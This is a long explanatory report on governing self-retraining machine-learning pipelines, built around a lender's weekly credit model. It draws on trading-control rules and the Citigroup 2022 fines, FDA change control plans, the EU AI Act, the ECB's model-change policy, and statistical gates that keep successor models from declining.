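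RTS 6 requires a firm to record who made and who approved each material change, on the assumption that both are people. When a pipeline retrains an algorithm overnight, nobody makes the change in the ordinary sense, so the firm needs to name someone who is responsible for whatever the pipeline does. Firms must also compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and others. A lender can similarly check its log of approved loans against its bank statements, which the pipeline cannot edit.

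### Who controls the limits

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates who may set such limits. Only members can trade directly on an exchange, so other investors send orders through a member broker. Some brokers used to let clients trade in the broker's name without filtering their orders, or relied on the clients to run the checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended both practices with Rule 15c3-5. The broker is responsible for all trading in its name, and the SEC thought the checks too important to leave to a client who "would be policing itself".

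The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) puts the limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must block orders that exceed set credit or capital thresholds, have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

Brokers may buy their control software from a company independent of the client, but they may not let anyone else adjust the limits. SEC staff confirmed in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that even a client in the same corporate group as the broker may not adjust them. The EU has an equivalent rule for firms that give clients direct access to exchanges.

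Many brokers had asked for more flexibility because orders often pass through two brokers, and the one that deals with the investor knows more about that investor's finances and intentions. The SEC partly agreed. The broker with exchange access may hand over certain legal checks to another registered broker that has better access to the investor, but it must keep control of the financial limits and remains responsible for everything.

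The same division would work for the lender. Its pipeline has more information than anyone about this week's applicants, so it can reasonably supply forecasts that help people choose a limit. It should not set the limit, because it would then be like the client who runs his own checks.

Some brokers have given up control without quite intending to. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists firms that let a trading venue set the financial thresholds for their orders and took no part in the decision. A lender could make the same mistake by accepting the default settings of a cloud provider's retraining software.

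### Hard and soft blocks

ESMA distinguishes two types of pre-trade control. A hard block stops an order, and traders cannot override it, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit first. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance functions. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can still go ahead. EU firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones too. It also recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order.

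A block is soft if the trading desk can release a blocked order by itself, whatever the firm calls the block. Traders must also not be able to evade a hard block by splitting the order. RTS 6 lets a firm send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and the risk function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

Soft blocks make little sense in a pipeline that runs without people. If the software can dismiss its own warnings, it will dismiss them as instructed. The lender should send each warning to an employee and hold back the successor model until that person responds.

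#### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The order system treated this as 58 million units of a share index and created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft, and the trader overrode all 646 with one click. A second window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

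| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade at the end | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries in about 14 minutes. Its system suspended many orders after they had been partly filled. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The trader noticed an unexpected position, found the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders, but Citigroup lost $48 million.

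Most of the orders got through because the hard block applied to each order separately. It stopped anything above $2 billion, but the 291 orders that passed averaged only about $0.67 billion. London had no hard block on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have stopped every order.

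London had a soft block on the total, at $100 million. It was triggered, but because a data feed was down, it showed only a warning that the system could not find the value. The same fault left the system without an index price, so it multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader used this figure to check the order, and it looked like the intended sale. A check that cannot get its data should therefore block the action, just as a missing field should hold back a successor model.

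The people watching the trading did not stop it either. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. According to the PRA, another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without following a trade through all of them.

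The FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) records a further fine of €12,975,000 on the bank's German trading company, which had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London. Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reports that the German company was still responsible for the result.

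Citigroup's error began with a person's typing, but a limit on the total would have worked equally well against a faulty algorithm. Within two weeks, the London desk had hard blocks of $4 billion on the total and $250 million on each order.

### How well firms apply these controls

After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national supervisors examined pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

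The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) found that firms generally reported having the controls that the law requires. But at some firms the compliance function seemed to have no role in the controls, and at one the risk managers had none either. The people who ran the trading also handled the limits and alerts.

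In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not properly defined or documented who owned the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA required formal attestations of progress from two firms, according to its response *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

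These reviews relied largely on questionnaires, firms' own assessments and meetings, so they are better evidence that controls exist than that the controls would work in an emergency. Citigroup's London desk also had hard blocks, and a questionnaire might not have revealed that none applied to the total. A more convincing test would send a deliberately absurd order or bad successor model through a full copy of the system to see where it stops.

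Unclear ownership is a recurring weakness. A firm can finish the technical job of installing a price collar, but somebody has to keep checking that the collar is still in the right place. A retraining pipeline makes this harder because the model may change 52 times between annual reviews of its limits.

### When fixed limits go out of date

A limit that suited last year's market may be wrong today. Suppose the lender normally makes £2 million of loans a day and caps the total at £3 million. If lending grows by 2% a month, an ordinary day will reach the cap after about 21 months, and the system will start turning away good applicants. If lending halves instead, the cap will be three times the normal amount and offer much less protection, but nobody is likely to complain.

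Citigroup had a limit that was out of date in this way. Its trading system suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. They did not review it again until after the error of May 2022. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended additional orders and reduced the amount sold.

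The usual reply is that people can revise the limits on a slower cycle than the pipeline retrains its models. The lender might retrain weekly and review its limits every quarter. ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit is triggered and to use the counts when they revise it. A limit that never blocks anything may be too loose, or it may guard against something rare, so people have to interpret the count. ESMA also considers it good practice to test a control after every recalibration.

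Citigroup's experience shows that a slower cycle can stop altogether. An expiry date on threshold changes is a simple safeguard. FINRA advises firms to document their reasons for adjusting a threshold and to make sure that temporary adjustments revert to the earlier value. Had the 15% threshold expired after 90 days, it would have returned to 5% by the summer of 2020 unless somebody had made a case for keeping it. The drawback is that a limit may tighten at a bad moment because the person who should have renewed it was away.

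A quarterly review is much too slow for some limits. A price collar has to follow the share price through the day, and ESMA considers it good practice to update controls automatically during trading where feasible. People can fix the formula and let the limit's value update automatically. For example, the collar might stay within 5% of the average price over the last ten minutes, but need a person's approval to go more than 15% from the previous day's close.

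The formula's inputs have to come from outside the system it limits. If the lender set its daily cap at 1.5 times the average lending of the past month, a model that approved a little too much each day would gradually raise its own cap. A fixed outer limit would keep the cap from rising too far. The lender could also base the cap on something the model does not affect, such as the lender's available capital.

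The procedure for making a revision can depend on its risk. Any employee on duty, or even the pipeline, could have permission to tighten a limit or press the stop switch, while loosening the limit or restarting the system would require two people from different teams. Tightening a limit makes the lender turn away customers it would have accepted, but it can approve them the next day, whereas it cannot take back a loan it has already paid out.

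## Approving the update procedure in advance

The lender's rule still sends every large change to a person, one at a time, but some of those changes are predictable. The lender may know months ahead that it might have to switch credit bureaus, and what test results would make the switch acceptable. Reviewers can then approve the change in advance, along with its limits and tests. An update plan approved in advance lists the changes an owner may make later and how to test each one. Reviewers judge the procedure once, and after that the pipeline only has to follow it.

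### Change plans for medical devices

American medical-device law has the most developed version of this idea. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a learning system, this could mean a new application after each important retraining. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the law, which lets a manufacturer make changes without a new application if they follow a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it.

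*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) recommends that AI developers include three parts in a plan. The 2025 reissue, which is the current version, recommends the same three.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, with the reason for each, how often it will happen and whether software will make it automatically |
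| Modification protocol | How to collect data, retrain, test and release for each change, with pass marks set beforehand |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect |

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, just as the lender compares each successor with its reference model and its predecessor. If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

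The statute applies similar reasoning when a new device is compared with an older one. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. That older device must be the version the FDA reviewed, without changes made later under a plan. A series of small changes therefore cannot become the starting point for another product until the FDA has cleared the changed version.

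#### Automatic updates

The FDA says it will consider plans that include updates software makes without a person, but it regards automatic updates as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on how far the updates can go. Updates could be yearly or continuous, and the same everywhere or different at each hospital.

However, a plan removes only the need for the FDA to approve each change. Manufacturers must still review and approve design changes under their own quality systems. The FDA has rewritten its rules for those systems around an international standard, ISO 13485, effective February 2026, but considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones. A manufacturer that wants its software to release updates on its own would have to show how it still meets these requirements, and the FDA recommends discussing automatic updates with the agency before submitting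 an application.

#### What a plan cannot cover

Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and they can rarely alter the patients or conditions it is for. The FDA gives several invented examples of changes that would need a new application:

- A company retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, as planned, and finds that it can now predict a crisis before it begins. The company cannot add this claim, because the plan contained no test for predictions.
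- Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays learns to detect collapsed lungs equally well. Nobody listed that use.
- A company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. The change was on the list, but the company did not follow the procedure.

Departing from a plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

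The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, a total that includes devices without plans. Most of the AI plans the FDA had reviewed by December 2024 were for machine-learning devices. The FDA's separate advice for all device types, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), was still a draft in May 2026.

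### One device updated under a plan

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes its output as additional information for a doctor's overall assessment. The FDA's database records that Imvaria applied for clearance of "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", meaning with a predetermined change control plan, on 30 June 2025 and received it on 7 November. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the plan as part of the device's original 2024 authorisation.

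The planned change was large. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these three is missing, the software falls back on version 1. Under the lender's rule, a new algorithm would need approval.

The plan required version 2 to be less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 in both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software rules out. Imvaria ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

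| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because even the low end of each interval is far above −10. The results do not establish that it is better than version 1, since it correctly classified only three more patients on each measure. The margin was also generous, since a 10-point fall in sensitivity from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 detects. The plan partly made up for this by also requiring version 2 to meet the original device's minimum standards of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%.

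None of the 300 patients was in the training data, but Imvaria had already used them to test version 1. Reusing them for every later version would gradually fit the software to those patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include Imvaria staff, acknowledge that this reuse was not a new independent validation. Fibresolve also differs greatly from a pipeline that replaces its own models, because people designed version 2 and made a single planned change.

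### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar exemption to high-risk systems. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover the lender's model if the lender operated in the EU. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change is exempt if the provider defined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The lender could therefore retrain every week without a new assessment each time, if its documentation covered the retraining. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

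The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write only that it will "retrain weekly on recent data" and argue that this covers every successor, however different. This is more worrying for credit models, because the Act lets their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company has to read the plan before the system enters service. FDA staff, by contrast, review a device manufacturer's list of changes and pass marks. A careful lender would write its plan in as much detail as the FDA expects.

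These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit models and other uses that the Act lists directly. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2028 as the date for medical devices and reports that the European Commission has proposed putting change plans into medical-device law as well. At present, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change.

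### A plan for the weekly model

The lender's plan could cover three changes, with invented limits. Every successor must also pass the usual gate.

| Planned change | Limits | Extra test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the model every week | Latest three years of labelled loans, same 60 variables, same algorithm | Average estimate within 5% of the reference model's | The predecessor stays in service |
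| Change the number of trees | Between 300 and 600, at most once a quarter | Three separate training runs all pass the gate | The old number stays |
| Switch to a second credit bureau | One named bureau, after 48 hours without data from the first | Fewer than 3% of decisions flip on 10,000 recent applications | Loan officers decide applications |

A new data supplier would normally need approval, so approving the change in the third row in advance saves the most time when something goes wrong. The lender can buy the second bureau's scores for its past loans now, train a spare model on them and run the test before any emergency. Without the plan, it would have to find reviewers after the first bureau had failed.

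The impact assessment should consider these changes together. The plan should forbid the pipeline from changing the number of trees and the bureau in the same week, because it would be hard to tell which change had affected the estimates. The plan should also expire, perhaps after a year, and the pipeline must not be able to edit the plan. Any amendment should go back to the people who approved the original.

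Reviewers can test a procedure in ways they cannot test a single model. If the lender has kept its old data, they can replay the plan over a two-year period that ended a year ago, during which the pipeline would have produced 104 successors. They can then see which ones the plan would have released and how the loans turned out. They can also insert faulty successors, such as one whose training data recorded incomes in pence, and check that the plan stops them.

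### Changes that nobody listed

A plan works best for changes like these three, where people can describe the change beforehand and name a test that would reveal a bad result. If an engineer or an agent proposes something else, such as a 61st variable, software can compare the new configuration with the plan and hold the successor for approval, which delays the lender but keeps it in control.

An unlisted change in the world is harder to handle. Suppose the government lets struggling borrowers skip six months of payments without being counted as late. Fewer loans now fall 90 days behind within a year, although borrowers are no better off, and each weekly refit lowers the model's estimates of default risk. The holdout has the same misleading labels, so the successors pass the gate. The comparison with the reference model may eventually stop one of them, but the pipeline will have followed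 the plan, and reviewers who look only at recorded defaults will find that the successor's lower estimates fit the data.

The plan should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the legal treatment of late payments staying the same, and stop automatic releases when any of them no longer holds. The lender would need to make someone responsible for monitoring these conditions. This will not catch every problem, because people may fail to list an important condition.

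Change plans work even less well for systems that redesign themselves. The agents at YouTube are useful partly because they propose changes that engineers have not thought of, so nobody can list those changes in advance. Reviewers could instead approve boundaries, for example by letting agents alter the network's structure but not the reward. The FDA accepts that more thorough testing may support a broader set of changes, but reviewers of a broader plan know less about what they are approving. Freyer and colleagues argue that change plans cannot accommodate open-ended learning, and that how flexible the plans are in practice depends on what the regulator will accept.

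### The ECB's limit on the benefit

Since 1 October 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) has let banks use a materially changed credit-risk model soon after submitting a complete application, even if nobody listed the change beforehand. The ECB (2026) requires one of the bank's internal control functions to confirm credibly that the model meets the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. The consultancy KPMG gives internal audit and the independent validation unit as examples of such functions.

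Banks previously had to wait for approval, often while running the old and new models side by side. Koranyi of Reuters notes that the ECB supervises just over 100 banks. It carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and banks' requests for a first approval or a material change triggered more than 90% of these investigations. A material change no longer automatically leads to an investigation, which leaves inspectors more time for the models that look riskiest.

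In return, the bank gets only a small part of any capital saving at first. Risk weights are the percentages that turn a bank's loans into risk-weighted assets. Until the ECB has inspected the new model, they may not fall below 98% of their current level. If the bank materially extends a model to other loans, the floor is 100%, so it gets no reduction.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, and its new model would lower them to €90 billion. Suppose also that the bank returns to its old model if the ECB rejects the new one. The table compares the ECB's approach with waiting for an inspection and with a hypothetical rule that has no floor.

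| Risk-weighted assets | Wait for inspection | Immediate use, no floor | Immediate use, 98% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inspection | €100 billion | €90 billion | €98 billion |
| After the ECB accepts the model | €90 billion | €90 billion | €90 billion |
| After the ECB rejects the model | €100 billion | €100 billion | €100 billion |

#### Why this weakens the motive for a bad change

Suppose the new model is badly wrong and inspectors reject it after 18 months. Without a floor, the bank would have had a reduction of €10 billion for all that time, and returning to the old model would not take back the profits it had made. With the floor, the reduction is only €2 billion. An even more favourable model that put the figure at €70 billion would still leave the bank at €98 billion, and would be much harder to defend to inspectors.

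The floor also gives a bank with a good model a reason to want the inspection. Until the inspection, the bank holds capital against €8 billion more in risk-weighted assets than its model calculates, which at a 12% capital requirement would be €960 million of extra capital. Without a floor, the bank would already have the full benefit of the model's lower figure and could only lose from an inspection.

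A change that raises risk weights takes full effect at once because the floor limits only reductions, so a bank that discovers its old model underestimated losses can correct the error without waiting.

A 2% reduction is still worth having, and a bank might seek several in a row. Five would lower the total by almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵) if each were measured from the level before it. The ECB should therefore measure every reduction from the last risk weights it inspected, but it did not specify in its announcement how it will treat successive changes. The ECB can also make a bank wait in "sensitive cases", a term KPMG points out it has not clearly defined. KPMG adds that a later inspection could force a bank to reverse a change. The policy is two months old, so it is too early to tell whether it leads banks to submit better models.

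The ECB's approach would not support weekly retraining by itself, since every material change still needs a full application. But the lender could apply a similar limit on benefits to the few successors that fall outside its plan. Suppose the reference model would approve 1,000 of this week's 2,000 applications and a new successor would approve 1,100. At least 5% of decisions would differ, so the lender's rule would require approval before release. The lender could instead release the successor but let it approve no more than 1,020 applications, 2% above the reference model's total, until reviewers had examined it. Loan officers would decide the other 80 applications that the successor would have approved.

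A sales team with targets for loan volume would then gain little by pushing through a lax model, and an honest mistake would do less damage. However, the cap limits only the number of loans, so a successor could reject 200 good borrowers, accept 200 bad ones and stay within it. The lender should therefore also hold back any successor that reverses many decisions, even if the total stays the same.

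## Testing each successor before it takes over

Under the lender's plan, the pipeline may release 52 successors a year without anyone reviewing each one, as long as each passes the gate. The gate described so far mainly checks the AUC, but a model can rank borrowers well and still be unfit for use, so the lender needs broader tests. It also has to choose which earlier model to compare each successor with, keep small losses and chance errors from adding up, and find enough labelled loans.

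### What the gate measures

The table gives a fuller gate for the lender, with invented pass marks. A point of AUC is 0.01.

| Property | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | AUC on the holdout | At most 0.5 points below the reference model |
| Accuracy by group | AUC for each region and age band | At most 2 points below the reference model in any group |
| Calibration | Average estimated default rate against the actual rate | Within a tenth of the actual rate |
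| Stability | Three training runs on the same data with different random settings | Under 1% of decisions differ between runs |
| Speed | Time to score an application | Under 0.2 seconds for 99% of applications |
| Agreement | Decisions that flip compared with the predecessor | Under 3% |

Calibration needs its own test because the AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. If a successor halved every estimate, its AUC would not change. But a lender that accepts anyone with an estimated default risk below 5% would start accepting people whose real risk was nearly 10%.

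*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applied both tests to a model that warns of dangerous falls in blood pressure in intensive care. A new version had to improve the AUC, and its average prediction had to be within 5 percentage points of the actual rate. That 5-point limit would be too loose for the lender, because only about 4% of its borrowers default and a model that estimated zero risk for everyone would meet it.

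Testing each group separately picks up losses that barely change the overall score. If one borrower in 20 lives in a region where the share of correct decisions falls by 10 percentage points, the overall share falls by only half a point. Small groups have few labelled loans, so their scores are noisier and their margins have to be wider.

The agreement test takes the least work, because comparing two models' decisions requires no labels. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system whose users set pass conditions based on the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that differ. One of the most popular conditions required the new model to be more accurate and capped the share of changed predictions.

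Every added test also gives a good successor another chance to fail. If each of the six tests wrongly failed a good model 5% of the time, independently of the others, the gate would reject about 26% of good models. This is usually tolerable for a weekly refit, since the predecessor stays in service for another week.

### Setting a non-inferiority margin

The lender's training data change by only one week in 156 between one model and the next, so a successor will rarely be measurably better than its predecessor. A gate that demanded proof of improvement would reject almost every successor, and the model in service would go out of date. The lender can instead ask for proof that the successor is not much worse. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and the largest loss it tolerates is the non-inferiority margin. The successor passes if

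lower confidence limit of (successor's score − comparison model's score) > −margin.

The test of Fibresolve's second version had this form, with a margin of 10 points.

The formula uses a confidence limit because the holdout is a sample. Suppose it contains 10,000 loans, of which 400 defaulted. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.78 then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly three times the lender's 0.5-point margin. Scoring both models on the same loans makes the comparison much more precise, because an unusually easy or hard sample affects both scores. If the sampling errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.98, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.28 points.

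In the first example, a successor that scored 0.778 passed the simple gate against a predecessor that scored 0.781. With this holdout, the difference of −0.3 points has a one-sided 95% lower limit of about −0.76 points. The successor fails because the data don't rule out a loss larger than 0.5 points.

China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, reverses the burden of proof. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the NMPA compares a model retrained on new data with the last version it registered. The manufacturer must submit the change for review if performance differs by a statistically significant amount, and can otherwise manage the change itself. The last registered version is a sensible reference, but with a small test set even a serious decline may not reach statistical significance. In a non-inferiority test, by contrast, too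 little data causes the successor to fail.

### How automatic approval lets models decline

If the lender compares each successor with its predecessor, each one may lose another 0.5 points. After 52 steps the permitted loss is 26 points, which would take the AUC from 0.781 to 0.521, barely better than guessing. The lender's fixed minimum of 0.75 would end the decline after six steps, but by then the model would have lost 3 points while passing every weekly comparison. If the lender compares each successor with the reference model instead, the total permitted loss stays at 0.5 points.

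A fall this steady usually has a persistent cause, such as a data feed that slowly gets worse. Random variation alone would rarely produce one, since it would make some successors better than their predecessors.

If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first, a problem drug regulators call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, tested whether automatic approval of medical software could lead to the same result. They simulated a company that kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic model, and an automatic policy that approved or rejected each version using newly collected data. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity or specificity improved and neither fell by more than 5 points.

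The table shows the average specificity of the last approved model in two of their experiments. Sensitivity followed almost the same pattern.

| Policy | What it does | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Keeps the first model | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Approves everything | Falls to guessing | 71.2% |
| Reset | Compares with the last approved model | 71.9% | 80.1% |
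| Baseline | Compares with the first model | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Compares with every approved model and limits the expected number of bad approvals | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Works like BAC, but relaxes after proven improvements | 78.2% | 79.9% |

In the first experiment, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Each change was acceptable by itself, but every pair of changes lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset approved about nine changes over 200 rounds, and both measures fell by about 7 points.

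Baseline did badly in the second experiment because it compared each proposal with the weak first model. The proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered, but nearly all of them were still better than the first model. Baseline therefore approved about 42 changes, including many that lost earlier gains. A lender would have the same problem if it never updated its reference model. When a successor is clearly better, the lender should have people review it so that it can become the new reference.

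#### Decline in one group

A rising average can hide a decline in one group. Suppose the lender averages the scores of two groups, and each week's successor gains 0.7 points in one and loses 0.5 in the other. After ten weeks the average is up by 1 point, but the second group is down by 5. A check that allowed each group to lose up to 0.5 points relative to the predecessor would have passed all ten successors.

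Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, proved that if the gate compares each group's score with a fixed starting level, the group's true score can never fall below that level by more than the tolerance plus twice the largest measurement error. With a tolerance of 2 points and a largest measurement error of 1.5, the limit is 5 points, however many successors the pipeline releases. If the gate instead compares each group's score with its score under the previous model, the total loss has no fixed limit.

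The simulations had six groups, and these results are for versions where changes that helped some groups had a strong tendency to hurt others. When the gate compared each group's level with its level under the predecessor, some group fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs. When the gate used the starting level for comparison instead, this happened in under 1% of runs, but in up to 66% of runs some group still fell more than 20 points below the best level it had reached. Comparing each group with its own best level reduced that share to 2% or less, but the gate also rejected more useful changes.

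Hamm and Zhang also had a small language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions for six types of maths problem. In 13 of 30 runs with no check on individual types, performance on at least one type fell more than 20 points below its starting level. Later changes had repaired the loss by the end of all 13 runs. If the lender's reviewers tested only the current model each quarter, they could miss a similar loss even though the faulty models had already decided real applications.

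### Limiting wrong approvals over many releases

Even a gate with the right margin sometimes passes a bad successor by chance. Suppose it wrongly passes an unacceptable model 5% of the time, every successor is unacceptable and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one wrong approval in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93,

or 93%. This is the worst case. If only five of the 52 successors were unacceptable, the chance would be about 23%.

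The lender could use a Bonferroni correction, which divides a 5% allowance equally among the 52 tests, giving each about 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any wrong approval in the year to at most 5%, but makes the gate much harder to pass. With the holdout of 10,000 loans, a successor would have to score about 0.36 points higher than the reference model to show that it was not more than 0.5 points worse. A successor exactly as good as the reference model would pass about 10% of the time, compared with 56% under the ordinary 5% test.

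The BAC policy of Feng and colleagues uses its allowance for bad approvals more flexibly. It limits the expected number of bad approvals in any recent window, and in their simulations the limit was 0.2 over 15 rounds. Each new candidate uses part of the allowance, which becomes available again when that candidate's tests leave the window. The policy compares the candidate with earlier approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, so the extra comparisons do not use more of the allowance. BABR increases its allowance whenever a model proves better than the last proven improvement.

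Testing each successor delays improvements. When the simulated company retrained on a growing set of data for 40 rounds, every policy that updated the model ended with a specificity of about 95% or 96%. But average specificity over the whole period was 92.8% under Blind and 85.8% under BAC, compared with 68.8% with no updates. Feng and colleagues concluded that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. As one possible solution, they suggested that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

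#### Later approval methods

In 2022, Feng and colleagues, including four FDA scientists, found ways to approve more good changes at the same error rate. When a change passes, their methods transfer its share of the error allowance to later tests. They also account for how similar successive models are. In the most successful method, the developer specifies in advance exactly how it expects to retrain the model, and changes that stay close to this plan get more leeway. With 15 tests on 800 cases, this method approved 5.5 changes on average and reached a final AUC of 0.80, compared with two changes and 0.75 for a Bonferroni correction. The method suits an automated pipeline well because the pipeline's code already specifies how it will retrain the model.

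Researchers have since applied similar limits to AI systems that modify themselves. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance that a whole run includes even one change that brings no improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) gives each proposed change a smaller share of the total allowance than the last, so the sequence can continue without a fixed end. The parts of this method have published proofs, but Sengupta does not prove that the combination is safe, and the method may end up rejecting changes indefinitely.

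Most of these guarantees assume that the population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) instead describes a system that runs several approval policies side by side and gives more weight to those with better recent results. The system can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, which for the lender would mean sending the application to a loan officer.

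Feng tested the method on ten years of hospital records, with a model that predicted deaths and retrained every quarter. The error score of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method kept the average at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but Feng considers that too risky to use in practice. The method also needs labels soon after every round, and the lender has to wait a year for them.

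### Why a reused holdout wears out

Any holdout will favour some models over others by chance. Suppose the lender tests 100 models on the same 1,000 loans, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best one will appear to be about 83% accurate. If a pipeline releases this model and builds its next candidates from it, their scores will retain some of that luck, and choosing the best of them will select for luck again.

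Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three causes of this problem. Choosing the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and running many tests makes some error likely. Both would happen even with fresh data each time, and ordinary statistical corrections can deal with them. The third cause is reusing the holdout data, because past results on it influence the design of later candidates. Ordinary tests assume that candidates are independent of the data used to evaluate them, which is then no longer true.

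Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Hiding the scores is not enough. Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who learned only whether each change had passed. The developer started with the best possible model and tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases, continuing in any direction that passed. An ordinary gate approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the gate indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, although the AUC had fallen by an average of 0.025.

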